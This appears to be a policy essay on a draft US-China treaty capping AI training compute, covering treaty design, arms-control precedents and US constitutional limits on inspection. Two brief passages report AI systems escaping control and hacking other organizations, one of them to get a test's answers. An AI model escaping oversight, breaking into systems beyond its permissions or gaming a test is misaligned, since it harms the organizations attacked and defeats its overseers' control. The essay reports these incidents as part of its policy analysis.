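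Baruch wanted to abolish the veto over punishment. Few senators today would let foreign governments order an American company to surrender its chips, so the United States would probably insist on keeping the veto. The agreement could still give the other side a peaceful response that needs no vote. If a country refused an inspection, for example, its partners could stop selling it AI chips after 30 days. As with the Iran sanctions, the accused country could not veto this response. But a government that already wanted to stop the sales might request an inspection that it expected the other side to refuse.

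Negotiators would also need to check whether one country could veto routine decisions, such as appointments. Since 1995, a ruling by a World Trade Organization panel has taken effect unless the loser appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States could not block rulings against it, but appointing appeal judges still required consensus. It refused to approve new judges, and the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. A country that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

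The MIRI draft has the same weakness, because both powers must agree on the technical body's budget and on its head, who serves a four-year term. Either could shut down inspections by refusing to approve a budget or a successor. To prevent this, the agreement could keep the previous year's budget in force and leave the current head in office until the two governments agree on a change. The United States might then have to keep funding the body and working with a head it no longer trusted.

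## Caps on compute

A veto protects the United States from new rules it has not accepted, but a limit the Senate has approved can still hold back American companies. In a two-page treaty, for example, the United States and China could each promise not to train any AI system with more than 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would create no council or inspectorate, and each government would monitor the other with its own intelligence agencies. No foreign official could give an American company an order, so the treaty would meet most of Bolton and Rabkin's demands. Many senators would still vote against it because American companies would have to stop training models as large as the ones that put them ahead.

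In Patrick's terms, the treaty would reduce the country's autonomy but not its authority. The objection has no basis in constitutional law. The Senate approved a limit on American warships on the Great Lakes in 1818 and has approved many arms limits since. The objection is about national power, so changes to voting rules or inspections cannot resolve it.

### Stopping while ahead

President Trump stated the objection to reporters on September 26, after a summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Earlier that week he told the United Nations that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", as quoted in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

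His government does talk to China about AI. The day before Trump's remark, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" alongside the hotline for reporting incidents. It promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits but mentioned no limits, according to the announcement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

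*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025), published in the online magazine Lawfare, argues that the United States has the most to lose from a limit because it leads in AI, which will strengthen the economies and armed forces of the leading countries. It also argues that governments break their promises when their security or prosperity is at stake. If American companies obeyed a limit and Chinese companies did not, China could catch up or move ahead. McBride and Thierer doubted that anyone could prevent this, because inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would refuse. They favored dialogue but thought it would be "foolish for the United States to tie its own hands".

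Their point about access is weaker against a compute cap than against the broad safety standards they mostly had in mind, since inspectors can count chips without reading code. They also gave little weight to the danger of losing control of AI. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders recounted in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

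Defenders of a cap can reply, first, that it could preserve the American lead. Under the MIRI draft, American companies would keep their existing models, while Chinese companies could not train new ones on the same scale. The United States would also keep more chips to run its models on. The lead would last only if China could not steal the American models or catch up by using better algorithms below the cap. Scher and colleagues don't make this argument. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The United States would not lose much by giving up a lead that short, but a successful cheater could also erase it quickly.

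The other reply is that the lead is worthless if the winner of the race cannot control what it builds. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, compared the problem to nuclear arms control, saying that Ronald Reagan had been "smart enough" to see that he needed a treaty with Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

Opponents of a cap have to assume that American companies can control more powerful systems, and that building them first brings a lasting advantage. Supporters have to assume that the danger comes from systems above the cap, that someone would catch a cheater in time, and that China's leaders fear either the technology or getting caught. Two senators who agree on every legal question could still vote differently because one thinks the chance of disaster is 10% and the other thinks it is 0.1%.

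### Turning the cap into chips

A training cap limits the number of chips multiplied by the time they run. According to the MIRI draft, 16 H100s take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about 100 weeks to reach 10^24, which implies that each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second.

A run of 10^24 FLOP would take four weeks on 400 chips. Those chips would cost about $12.5 million at 2025 prices, and satellites would probably not find them, so a government could cheaply exceed the cap by a small amount. Exceeding it by a lot would be much harder, because the same 400 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Doing so in 16 weeks would require 10,000 chips and about 14 megawatts of power.

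A fixed cap becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, then after four years a training run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a model that would have taken 81 times as much computation at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to keep it equally strict.

| Years after the start | Cap as strict as the original | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
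| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 100 weeks |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 33 weeks |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 11 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 26 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

By the fourth year, a cluster too small to require registration could exceed the cap in nine days. Governments would then have to register smaller clusters, which would bring more laboratories and small companies under the rules. The draft's restrictions on AI research are meant to slow this process, but they raise free speech problems.

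So a cap that nobody can change will not stay as strict as the one the Senate approved, and a cap that an international body can lower brings back the objection to delegated rule-making. Negotiators could avoid both problems by putting the reductions in the treaty:

> The training limit is 10^24 FLOP in the first year. On each anniversary it falls to one third of its previous level, until it reaches 10^22 FLOP. Any other change requires each Party's approval under its own constitution.

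Senators would then consent to every reduction in advance. But the schedule depends on a forecast. If the computation needed fell fivefold each year, after three years the cap would allow models that would originally have taken almost five times the first limit. If it only halved each year, American companies would after three years face a limit more than three times as strict as the one they started with.

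### Battleships and bomb tests

The United States accepted a cap on its battleships in 1922, even though it could probably have outbuilt everyone else. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No international body administered the limits, and no foreign inspectors visited American shipyards. Lodge, who had fought the League three years earlier, helped negotiate the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 1.

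The negotiators expected technology to change, so they agreed to hold a conference after eight years to consider whether new developments required new terms. Any revision would therefore come from governments rather than a standing body. Eight years would be far too long for AI. If efficiency tripled each year, a fixed cap would by then allow models that would have required more than 6,000 times the capped amount of computation at the start.

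The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies soon competed by building more of them. AI developers could respond to a training cap in a similar way, for example by letting finished models work longer on each problem, which takes more computation but no additional training.

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, is a closer match for a numerical cap. The limit was about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and critics complained that it hardly restrained anyone. But the Senate took 16 years to approve it, mainly because the two sides could not agree on how to measure an explosion. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from distant seismic signals. The hard rock at the main Soviet test site carried those signals better than the ground in Nevada, so some early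 estimates were too high. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. In 1988 each country measured a test at the other's site. A new protocol later allowed such measurements regularly, and the Senate then approved the treaty 98-0.

The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI cap needs a similar margin, because inspectors who know only how many chips ran and for how long may misjudge the total compute by a factor of two. Because the MIRI draft treats a breach of the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, a measuring error could be used to justify an attack. A margin would let cheaters exceed the cap slightly, but by far less than they would need to build a much more powerful model.

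### Equal limits, ratios and ways out

In May 1972, President Nixon agreed to a five-year freeze on missile launchers that left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054. He could defend the gap because the United States had more bombers and more missiles with several warheads, neither of which the freeze counted. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, was dissatisfied and proposed an amendment urging the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35. In 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed in outline on equal ceilings of 2,400 missiles and bombers.

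An equal cap on the size of each training run would pass Jackson's test, and it would favor the United States because it wouldn't limit the total number of chips. If the United States had a million chips, it could run many more copies of its models than a country with 200,000, even under the same limit on training. An equal cap on total chips would be much worse for the United States. If both countries were limited to 200,000, it would have to idle 800,000.

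A ratio could preserve the American advantage in chips, but the weaker country would have to accept permanent second place. Many Japanese naval officers resented the lower ratio Japan accepted in the Washington Naval Treaty. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. China would probably refuse a ratio from the start. Negotiators would do better to set an equal limit on training and no limit on the total number of chips, although the country with more chips could then pull ahead faster if it broke the agreement.

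Expiry dates suit the sovereigntist demand for continuing consent, since a treaty that lapses after five years needs a new vote to continue. But both sides would know when the limits might end, and could stockpile chips and prepare training runs to start the next day.

Most arms control treaties last indefinitely but let a country leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice and without a Senate vote. The clause answers much of sovereigntists' fear of being trapped. The notice period matters most to treaty partners, because a country with 100,000 H100s could train a model with 10^26 FLOP within 12 days of leaving. The agreement should keep the cap and all inspections in force until the notice period ends. This would give the other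 side six months to prepare, but it would not stop the country from training the model after it leaves.

The MIRI draft makes leaving riskier because its article on the use of force also covers countries outside the agreement. A president who withdrew could lawfully let American companies train larger models, but the remaining members might claim a right to attack their data centers. Limiting that article to members would make the American right to leave more meaningful, and it would also make leaving safer for China.

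### Paying the owners of chips

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays the owner, so the legal question is how much a cap would cost taxpayers.

A ban on large training runs probably wouldn't require the government to compensate chip owners, because they could still use their chips for other work. Courts usually decide whether such rules require compensation by the test in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Even an order to shut chips down might not require payment. In 1942 the government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation, partly because the government had never taken possession of the mines.

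Owners would have a stronger claim to compensation if the government took their chips. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government had to pay farmers for the part of their raisin crop it required them to hand over. An order to move chips, which the MIRI draft would impose on some small owners, falls between a cap on their use and a seizure. If the owners kept title, chose the facility and could use the chips remotely, a court would probably apply the *Penn Central* test. If federal agents took the chips away and controlled their use, the order would be much closer to the one in *Horne*.

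Congress could settle the matter by paying moving costs and buying any chips that owners had to surrender. Compensation would also help verification, since owners who expect to lose money have a reason to hide their chips. It would be affordable for small clusters, but compensating owners under an equal cap on total chips would cost far more. At 2025 prices, buying 800,000 H100s would cost $25 billion.

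### A limit enacted at home first

On September 23, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States without waiting for a treaty. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then submit their plans to the department and need its approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence.

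No foreign government would have any part in these decisions, but the objection about lost advantage still came up. Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and that a central argument against sweeping restrictions was that China would carry on while the United States slowed down. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. For them, a treaty that also bound China would be an improvement on the bill.

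The bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would be hard to turn into a treaty as written. The summary defines superintelligence by what it can do and gives no FLOP figure. The definition includes AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which some existing models arguably do. American regulators could test for such abilities, but China would have to trust their results. The number of operations is a cruder measure of danger, but each country can check the other's figure against its chips and electricity use.

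Acting first has a mixed history. In 1969, Nixon gave up American biological weapons before there was a treaty against them. The Soviet Union joined the resulting convention but secretly expanded its own program. Congress could reduce the risk of similar cheating by making a pause end after 180 days unless the president certified that China had adopted a comparable limit and that American agencies could check it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would need about that long to catch up, so the United States could still lose most of its lead if the attempt failed. China could also wait for the 180 days to pass.

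## Privacy and speech claims against monitoring code and models

A government can enforce a compute cap only if it can find out how many operations each developer's chips have performed. The MIRI draft would go much further. It would open training code, training data and models to foreign officials and restrict what researchers may publish and teach. Since a treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights, American companies and researchers could challenge each demand in court. They would probably lose a challenge to counting chips and win a challenge to limits on publishing research. The other demands fall between these two, with the case against reading code the weakest, the case against handing over a model stronger, and the case against reading training data the strongest.

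### Counting chips

Owning a chip is not speech, and courts let the government regulate conduct if it isn't aiming at a message. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest, because the government needed the cards to run the draft, whatever message he meant to send. A compute cap likewise applies regardless of what the finished model would output.

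Developers could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. They might argue that AI chips are to a chatbot what paper and ink are to a newspaper. But the tax fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers, whereas companies also use AI chips to design drugs and steer cars. The danger an agreement addresses also does not depend on a model persuading its readers.

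A register also forces owners to report facts, and forced statements can violate the First Amendment. Elon Musk's xAI is testing the limits of that protection in a lawsuit against California's AB 2013. Since January 2026, the law has required developers to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He faulted the company for "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

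The result depends on which test the courts apply. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three. Strict scrutiny is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say, and few laws survive it. For commercial speech, such as information that helps customers compare products, the government must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. The third test, the easiest to meet, covers statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Bernal used the second test and warned that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning. The company has appealed, and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has asked the appeals court to apply a more relaxed standard.

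The same appeals court blocked two other California disclosure laws in 2024. One made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, and the other made online services assess the risk that children would see harmful content. Both laws required companies to make judgments about contested subjects, but reporting a chip's serial number and location requires no such judgment.

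The register would go to officials, not the public, which further weakens a speech claim. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's argument that confidentially reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission was compelled speech. The draft would also send the register to China, and no American court has ruled on compelled reports to a foreign government. Sending it to China would probably strengthen an owner's complaint about security more than one about speech.

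### Reading training code

In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program. The government classified encryption software as a munition and told him he needed a license to publish it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court did not extend the ruling to object code, the version that machines run and people rarely read. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding precedent.

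Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The decision is still good law in that circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. A year later, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

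These cases protect people who want to share code. A developer under the MIRI draft would instead object to having to show inspectors code it wants to keep secret, so trade secret law would probably matter more.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Federal law required pesticide makers to submit health and safety data before they could sell a product. The Environmental Protection Agency disclosed some of Monsanto's data and used it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay for taking them. Whether it had to pay depended on what it had promised when the company submitted the data. Monsanto could claim compensation for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. After 1978 the law specified how the agency might use the data, so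 a company that still chose to submit it had no reason to expect secrecy.

Congress could therefore reduce the risk by stating in advance who would read a developer's code and what they could do with it. But the government would have to defend the comparison with pesticides. In *Horne*, the raisin case, it argued that farmers had accepted the terms by choosing to sell raisins, as Monsanto had by choosing to sell pesticides. The Court rejected that comparison, noting that raisins are "a healthy snack". A judge who thinks large training runs are dangerous would probably see them as closer to pesticides, while one who sees them as ordinary business might side with the developer.

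Even if the developer won, the usual remedy would be money. The Court refused to block the pesticide law because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterward.

### Handing over a model

Under the draft, inspectors could not take data away from a training site, but the technical body could still ask for a copy of the model, which seems to undo much of the protection.

For a new model, the loss might be modest. A run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 hours on one H100, which would cost less than $1 million at a rental price of $3 an hour. The developer's methods and data could be worth far more than the chip time. But the draft also counts further training of an existing model as a training run. If Anthropic spent 5 × 10^22 FLOP on improving one of its current models, the technical body could ask for the result, which would contain nearly everything the company had already built.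 The draft does not exclude models from the information the body would share with both governments.

Developers might argue that a model is speech. Their best precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority said that choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed is protected expression. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026) extends this reasoning to an AI company's choices of training data, goals and guardrails. In *Moody*, however, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that decisions about posts might not be protected if a company left them to an AI tool instead of having people make them.

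A federal court in Florida was the first to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her teenage son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge declined at that stage to hold that the output was speech, but let the company assert its users' right to receive it, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The case later settled. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, thinks courts should protect many chatbot answers. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, agrees about information and advice but treats some actions by AI agents differently. His examples include an OpenAI model that escaped a test and broke into other organizations' computers to find the answers.

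Protecting a model's answers would not necessarily protect its weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that training algorithms are probably speech, because engineers write them for other engineers to read, but that weights are more like object code, because nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one. Barthold's argument applies better to a law governing what a model may say than to a demand for a copy of its weights.

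The government could probably get the copy, but *Monsanto* suggests it would have to compensate the company if it promised confidentiality and the model leaked. A claim over a leading company's best model could run to billions of dollars.

### Reading training data

A training set may contain public web pages, books, licensed archives and conversations with users. Scher and colleagues expect some sets to include health information, banking data and classified material. A cloud data center also holds the files of customers who may have nothing to do with AI. The people whose data is held in either place have privacy interests that the developer or cloud company cannot always waive for them.

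Older Supreme Court cases gave privacy claims little support. In the 1970s the Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect information people hand to a company, such as bank records and the phone numbers they dial. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that rule. The FBI had obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, from his phone companies without a warrant. Five justices ruled that it needed one, because the records revealed so much about his life and he could hardly avoid creating them. The decision left the older rule in place for ordinary business records.

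A cloud customer's bill for chip time looks like an ordinary business record, but a conversation with a chatbot about an illness is more like an email. The Sixth Circuit held in 2010 that investigators need a warrant to read emails stored with a provider. The government could reply that many users agreed to let the company train on their conversations, but that is different from agreeing to let Chinese officials read them. A warrant also has to describe what investigators are looking for, so one warrant could hardly justify reading the conversations of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything.

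The demand would also contradict current American policy. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. All nine justices accepted that Congress could act to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts business deals that would give China access to large amounts of Americans' health, financial or location data. Congress could exempt inspectors, but senators who voted to force TikTok's sale would find it awkward to support an exemption.

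Requiring a foreign inspector's approval also raises a speech problem. Because the draft does not limit the grounds for refusal, a Chinese inspector could reject a model trained on histories of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, which Chinese censors suppress. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that let a mayor decide, with almost no standards, who could put newspaper racks on sidewalks. American courts would probably object at least as strongly to giving a foreign official the same discretion over an American company's model.

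### Forbidding and reporting research

A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops speech before publication. American courts distrust prior restraints even more than punishments after publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, over the Nixon administration's objections. To stop a publication on security grounds, the government generally has to prove that it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

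In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from interviews and unclassified sources. The judge feared that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court decided whether the order had been constitutional.

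Defenders of the MIRI draft can point to the Atomic Energy Act, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone discovered it and has survived since 1946. Scher and colleagues cite the act as a precedent but acknowledge that its constitutionality is unresolved. The act also began with secrets the government already controlled, whereas the basic methods of AI are in textbooks and researchers around the world are improving them.

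The harm from a single AI paper would usually be harder to prove than the harm from a bomb design. If better methods reduce the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the improvement is about 10% a month, spread over the work of thousands of researchers. The government would have a stronger case against a discovery on the scale of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which Scher and colleagues cite as having reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. But their draft forbids whole categories of research without requiring proof that a particular paper is dangerous. The technical body could also change what is forbidden, so a professor might not know whether a lecture planned for next month would be legal.

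Mark and Scher reached a similar conclusion two months before Scher and his MIRI colleagues published the draft. They called research classification a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. They thought university research would have the strongest protection and commercial research might have less.

They were more optimistic about requiring government approval before a company releases a model, because courts accept some licensing systems with strict safeguards. The United States has moved in that direction without a statute. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the White House set up a voluntary review of new models in June 2026, backed by the threat of export controls. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress considers the clearance that followed in July a formal step toward government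 approval of public releases.

The digital rights group EFF, which fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, argues that export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models raise the same constitutional concerns. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) objects that American law normally punishes harmful speech after publication instead of requiring permission first. This objection is stronger against a ban on research papers than against a limit on training, because training a model does not involve publishing anything.

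#### Interviews and embedded auditors

To enforce the research ban, the draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers and keep track of where they work. In *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed a contempt judgment against a Marxist economist who had refused to answer the state attorney general's questions about a university lecture, and four of the justices emphasized academic freedom. The draft also requires penalties for prohibited research, so AI researchers could also invoke the Fifth Amendment to refuse to answer questions that could help convict them in an American court, though not questions that could only help convict them in China.

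Voluntary interviews would avoid most of these problems, but the researchers with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer. A list of public job changes would also avoid most of these problems, since the Supreme Court held in 1972 that people could not sue merely because they felt intimidated by the Army's monitoring of political activity.

Embedded auditors would be even harder to defend than interviews. The draft would allow them even in organizations that no longer do AI research, and a laboratory might be chosen because of what its scientists once studied. An auditor there could hear conversations and read messages unrelated to any training run. The auditor's job would be to learn what the scientists were thinking about, and a foreign government would receive the reports. A chip register, by contrast, requires facts about machines and reveals little about anyone's ideas.

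### Safer ways to check

The table ranks the five acts by the chance that an American court would block them. Handing over a model would come last if the acts were ranked by cost to taxpayers.

| Act, from least to most exposed | Most promising claim against it | Safer version | What the safer version leaves unverified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips | Search without a warrant | Owners' reports, checked against sales and power records | Small undeclared clusters, and what the chips did |
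| Reading training code | Loss of trade secrets | Review on site with no copies | Whether the developer ran the code it showed |
| Handing over a model | Compensation for trade secrets | Tests on the developer's own computers | Abilities the tests miss, and whether the developer uses the same model elsewhere |
| Reading training data | Privacy of users and customers | American officials keep the data and answer questions | Whether the answers are true |
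| Forbidding or reporting research | Prior restraint and compelled speech | Limits on training and federal funding | Theory, small experiments and work published abroad |

Measuring computation without reading content would avoid most of the legal problems. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert when the total reaches a set fraction of the limit, without looking at the customer's code or data. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the alert might come at half, or 140,000 H100-hours. But a customer who split a run of 10^24 FLOP equally among three companies would use only about 93,000 H100-hours at each, and none would raise an alert. To detect this, the companies would have to identify their customers and share the totals with a regulator. Even then, the regulator would know how much the customer had computed but not whether it had used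 a prohibited method.

Reviewing code on site protects trade secrets better than sending copies abroad, although an experienced inspector can remember a clever idea. Without a copy, she also needs another way to check later whether the developer changed the code. She could keep a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short number calculated from the file. The number almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, and it reveals nothing about the code. She could compare it with the file on her next visit. A match would not prove that the developer had run that file. To check that, inspectors would need to repeat part of the run, and methods for doing this privately are still immature.

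Keeping training data in American custody would answer the privacy objection most directly. The copyright suit that The New York Times and other newspapers brought against OpenAI offers a recent model. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order that the company give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million user conversations, with identifying details removed and strict limits on their use. An American agency could hold training data on similar terms and let Chinese inspectors submit questions, such as whether the data included the outputs of a prohibited model. Each country would then have to trust the other's answers.

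Narrow definitions would help answer compelled speech claims. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask developers for facts rather than judgments. A developer could report the number of operations, the size of its data set and the results of agreed tests without declaring that its model was dangerous. But inspectors would then learn little about dangers that nobody had designed a test for.

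A law on research could forbid large training runs that use an unapproved method but let anyone publish or discuss the method. Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic restrictions could start with publication and funding, but limits on funding would be much easier to defend in court. The government can stop paying for research, as it did in 2014 with experiments that might make influenza viruses more dangerous, but it could rarely stop a professor from publishing work that someone else had funded.

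If Congress still wanted a power to stop publication in an emergency, it would have to provide for prompt judicial review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a film censor must either approve a film quickly or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. An AI law could give the government a few days to prove to a judge, in a closed hearing, that a specific paper would cause direct and immediate harm. Because the judge might refuse, or the method might already be online, a treaty partner could not rely on the United States to keep a discovery secret.

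Scientists can also keep secrets voluntarily, which raises no constitutional issue. Mark and Scher recount how the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues began withholding nuclear papers in 1940. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite worked well in a reactor. German scientists had made a faulty measurement of graphite, so they relied on heavy water and could never get enough of it. Voluntary secrecy would be much harder to sustain in AI, where researchers work for rival companies and universities in many countries.

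An agreement could combine several of these answers:

> Each Party will report the number of operations used in every training run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors may read training code at the site but may take away only its cryptographic fingerprint. The host Party will keep custody of personal data, and its officials will answer inspectors' written questions about it. This Agreement does not restrict the publication, teaching or discussion of research.

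The last sentence would remove the provision most likely to fail in an American court. It would also let better methods spread freely, so the cap would have to fall faster than under an effective research ban, and the chip register would cover more university laboratories.

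## American objections to foreign regulation of US AI firms

American AI companies already answer to foreign regulators. The European Union can fine them and demand access to their largest models, and Britain can secretly order a company to make encrypted data readable. Neither needed American consent to adopt these powers. Since February 2025, the Trump administration and House Republicans have responded with tariff threats, subpoenas, visa bans and a court filing. Their choice of targets is evidence of which features of an AI agreement would draw resistance.

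### What Europe and Britain require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The Act allows training above this threshold, while the MIRI draft would ban training at a tenth of that level. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, and can argue that its model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to the category.

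Most developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models above the threshold must also test them, assess and reduce their most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's AI Office can request the documentation. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model through the developer's ordinary interface or with deeper access that may include source code. The office can also require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from Europe. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

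These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The EU amended the act in 2026, but the main delays were to the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Those rules now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The amendment kept the 10^25 threshold and the date for enforcement against large-model developers. It also gave the AI Office more authority over applications that a company builds on its own model.

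Two other EU laws have caused more trouble with Washington. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and the largest ones to assess the risks they create, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. It already affects AI. In January 2026, the Commission opened a DSA investigation into sexualized images that people had made on X with the chatbot Grok. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest technology companies can favor their own services.

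Britain's Online Safety Act covers much of what the DSA does. A separate surveillance law, the Investigatory Powers Act, lets ministers order companies to keep data accessible to the authorities. In February 2025 newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, including those of users abroad. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British customers rather than build a way in. According to The National CIO Review's *FTC Warns Big Tech Not to Weaken U.S. Privacy Under Foreign Pressure*, Vance and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, reportedly pressed Britain to drop the demand. Gabbard announced in August that Britain had done so, but that autumn newspapers reported a new order limited to British users.

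### How Washington responded

At the Paris AI summit on February 11, 2025, Vance objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies", according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. He told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, as quoted in GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). Deseret News (2025) reported that he also called content moderation "authoritarian censorship" and refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain didn't sign either, while China did. In a part of the speech that wasn't about foreign governments, Vance warned that when large companies ask for safety regulation, they may want protection from smaller competitors.

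Ten days later, Trump signed the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025). It said that foreign digital taxes and regulations "violate American sovereignty" and promised tariffs in response to fines or other burdens that were discriminatory or disproportionate. It also ordered officials to investigate whether European and British rules undermined free speech.

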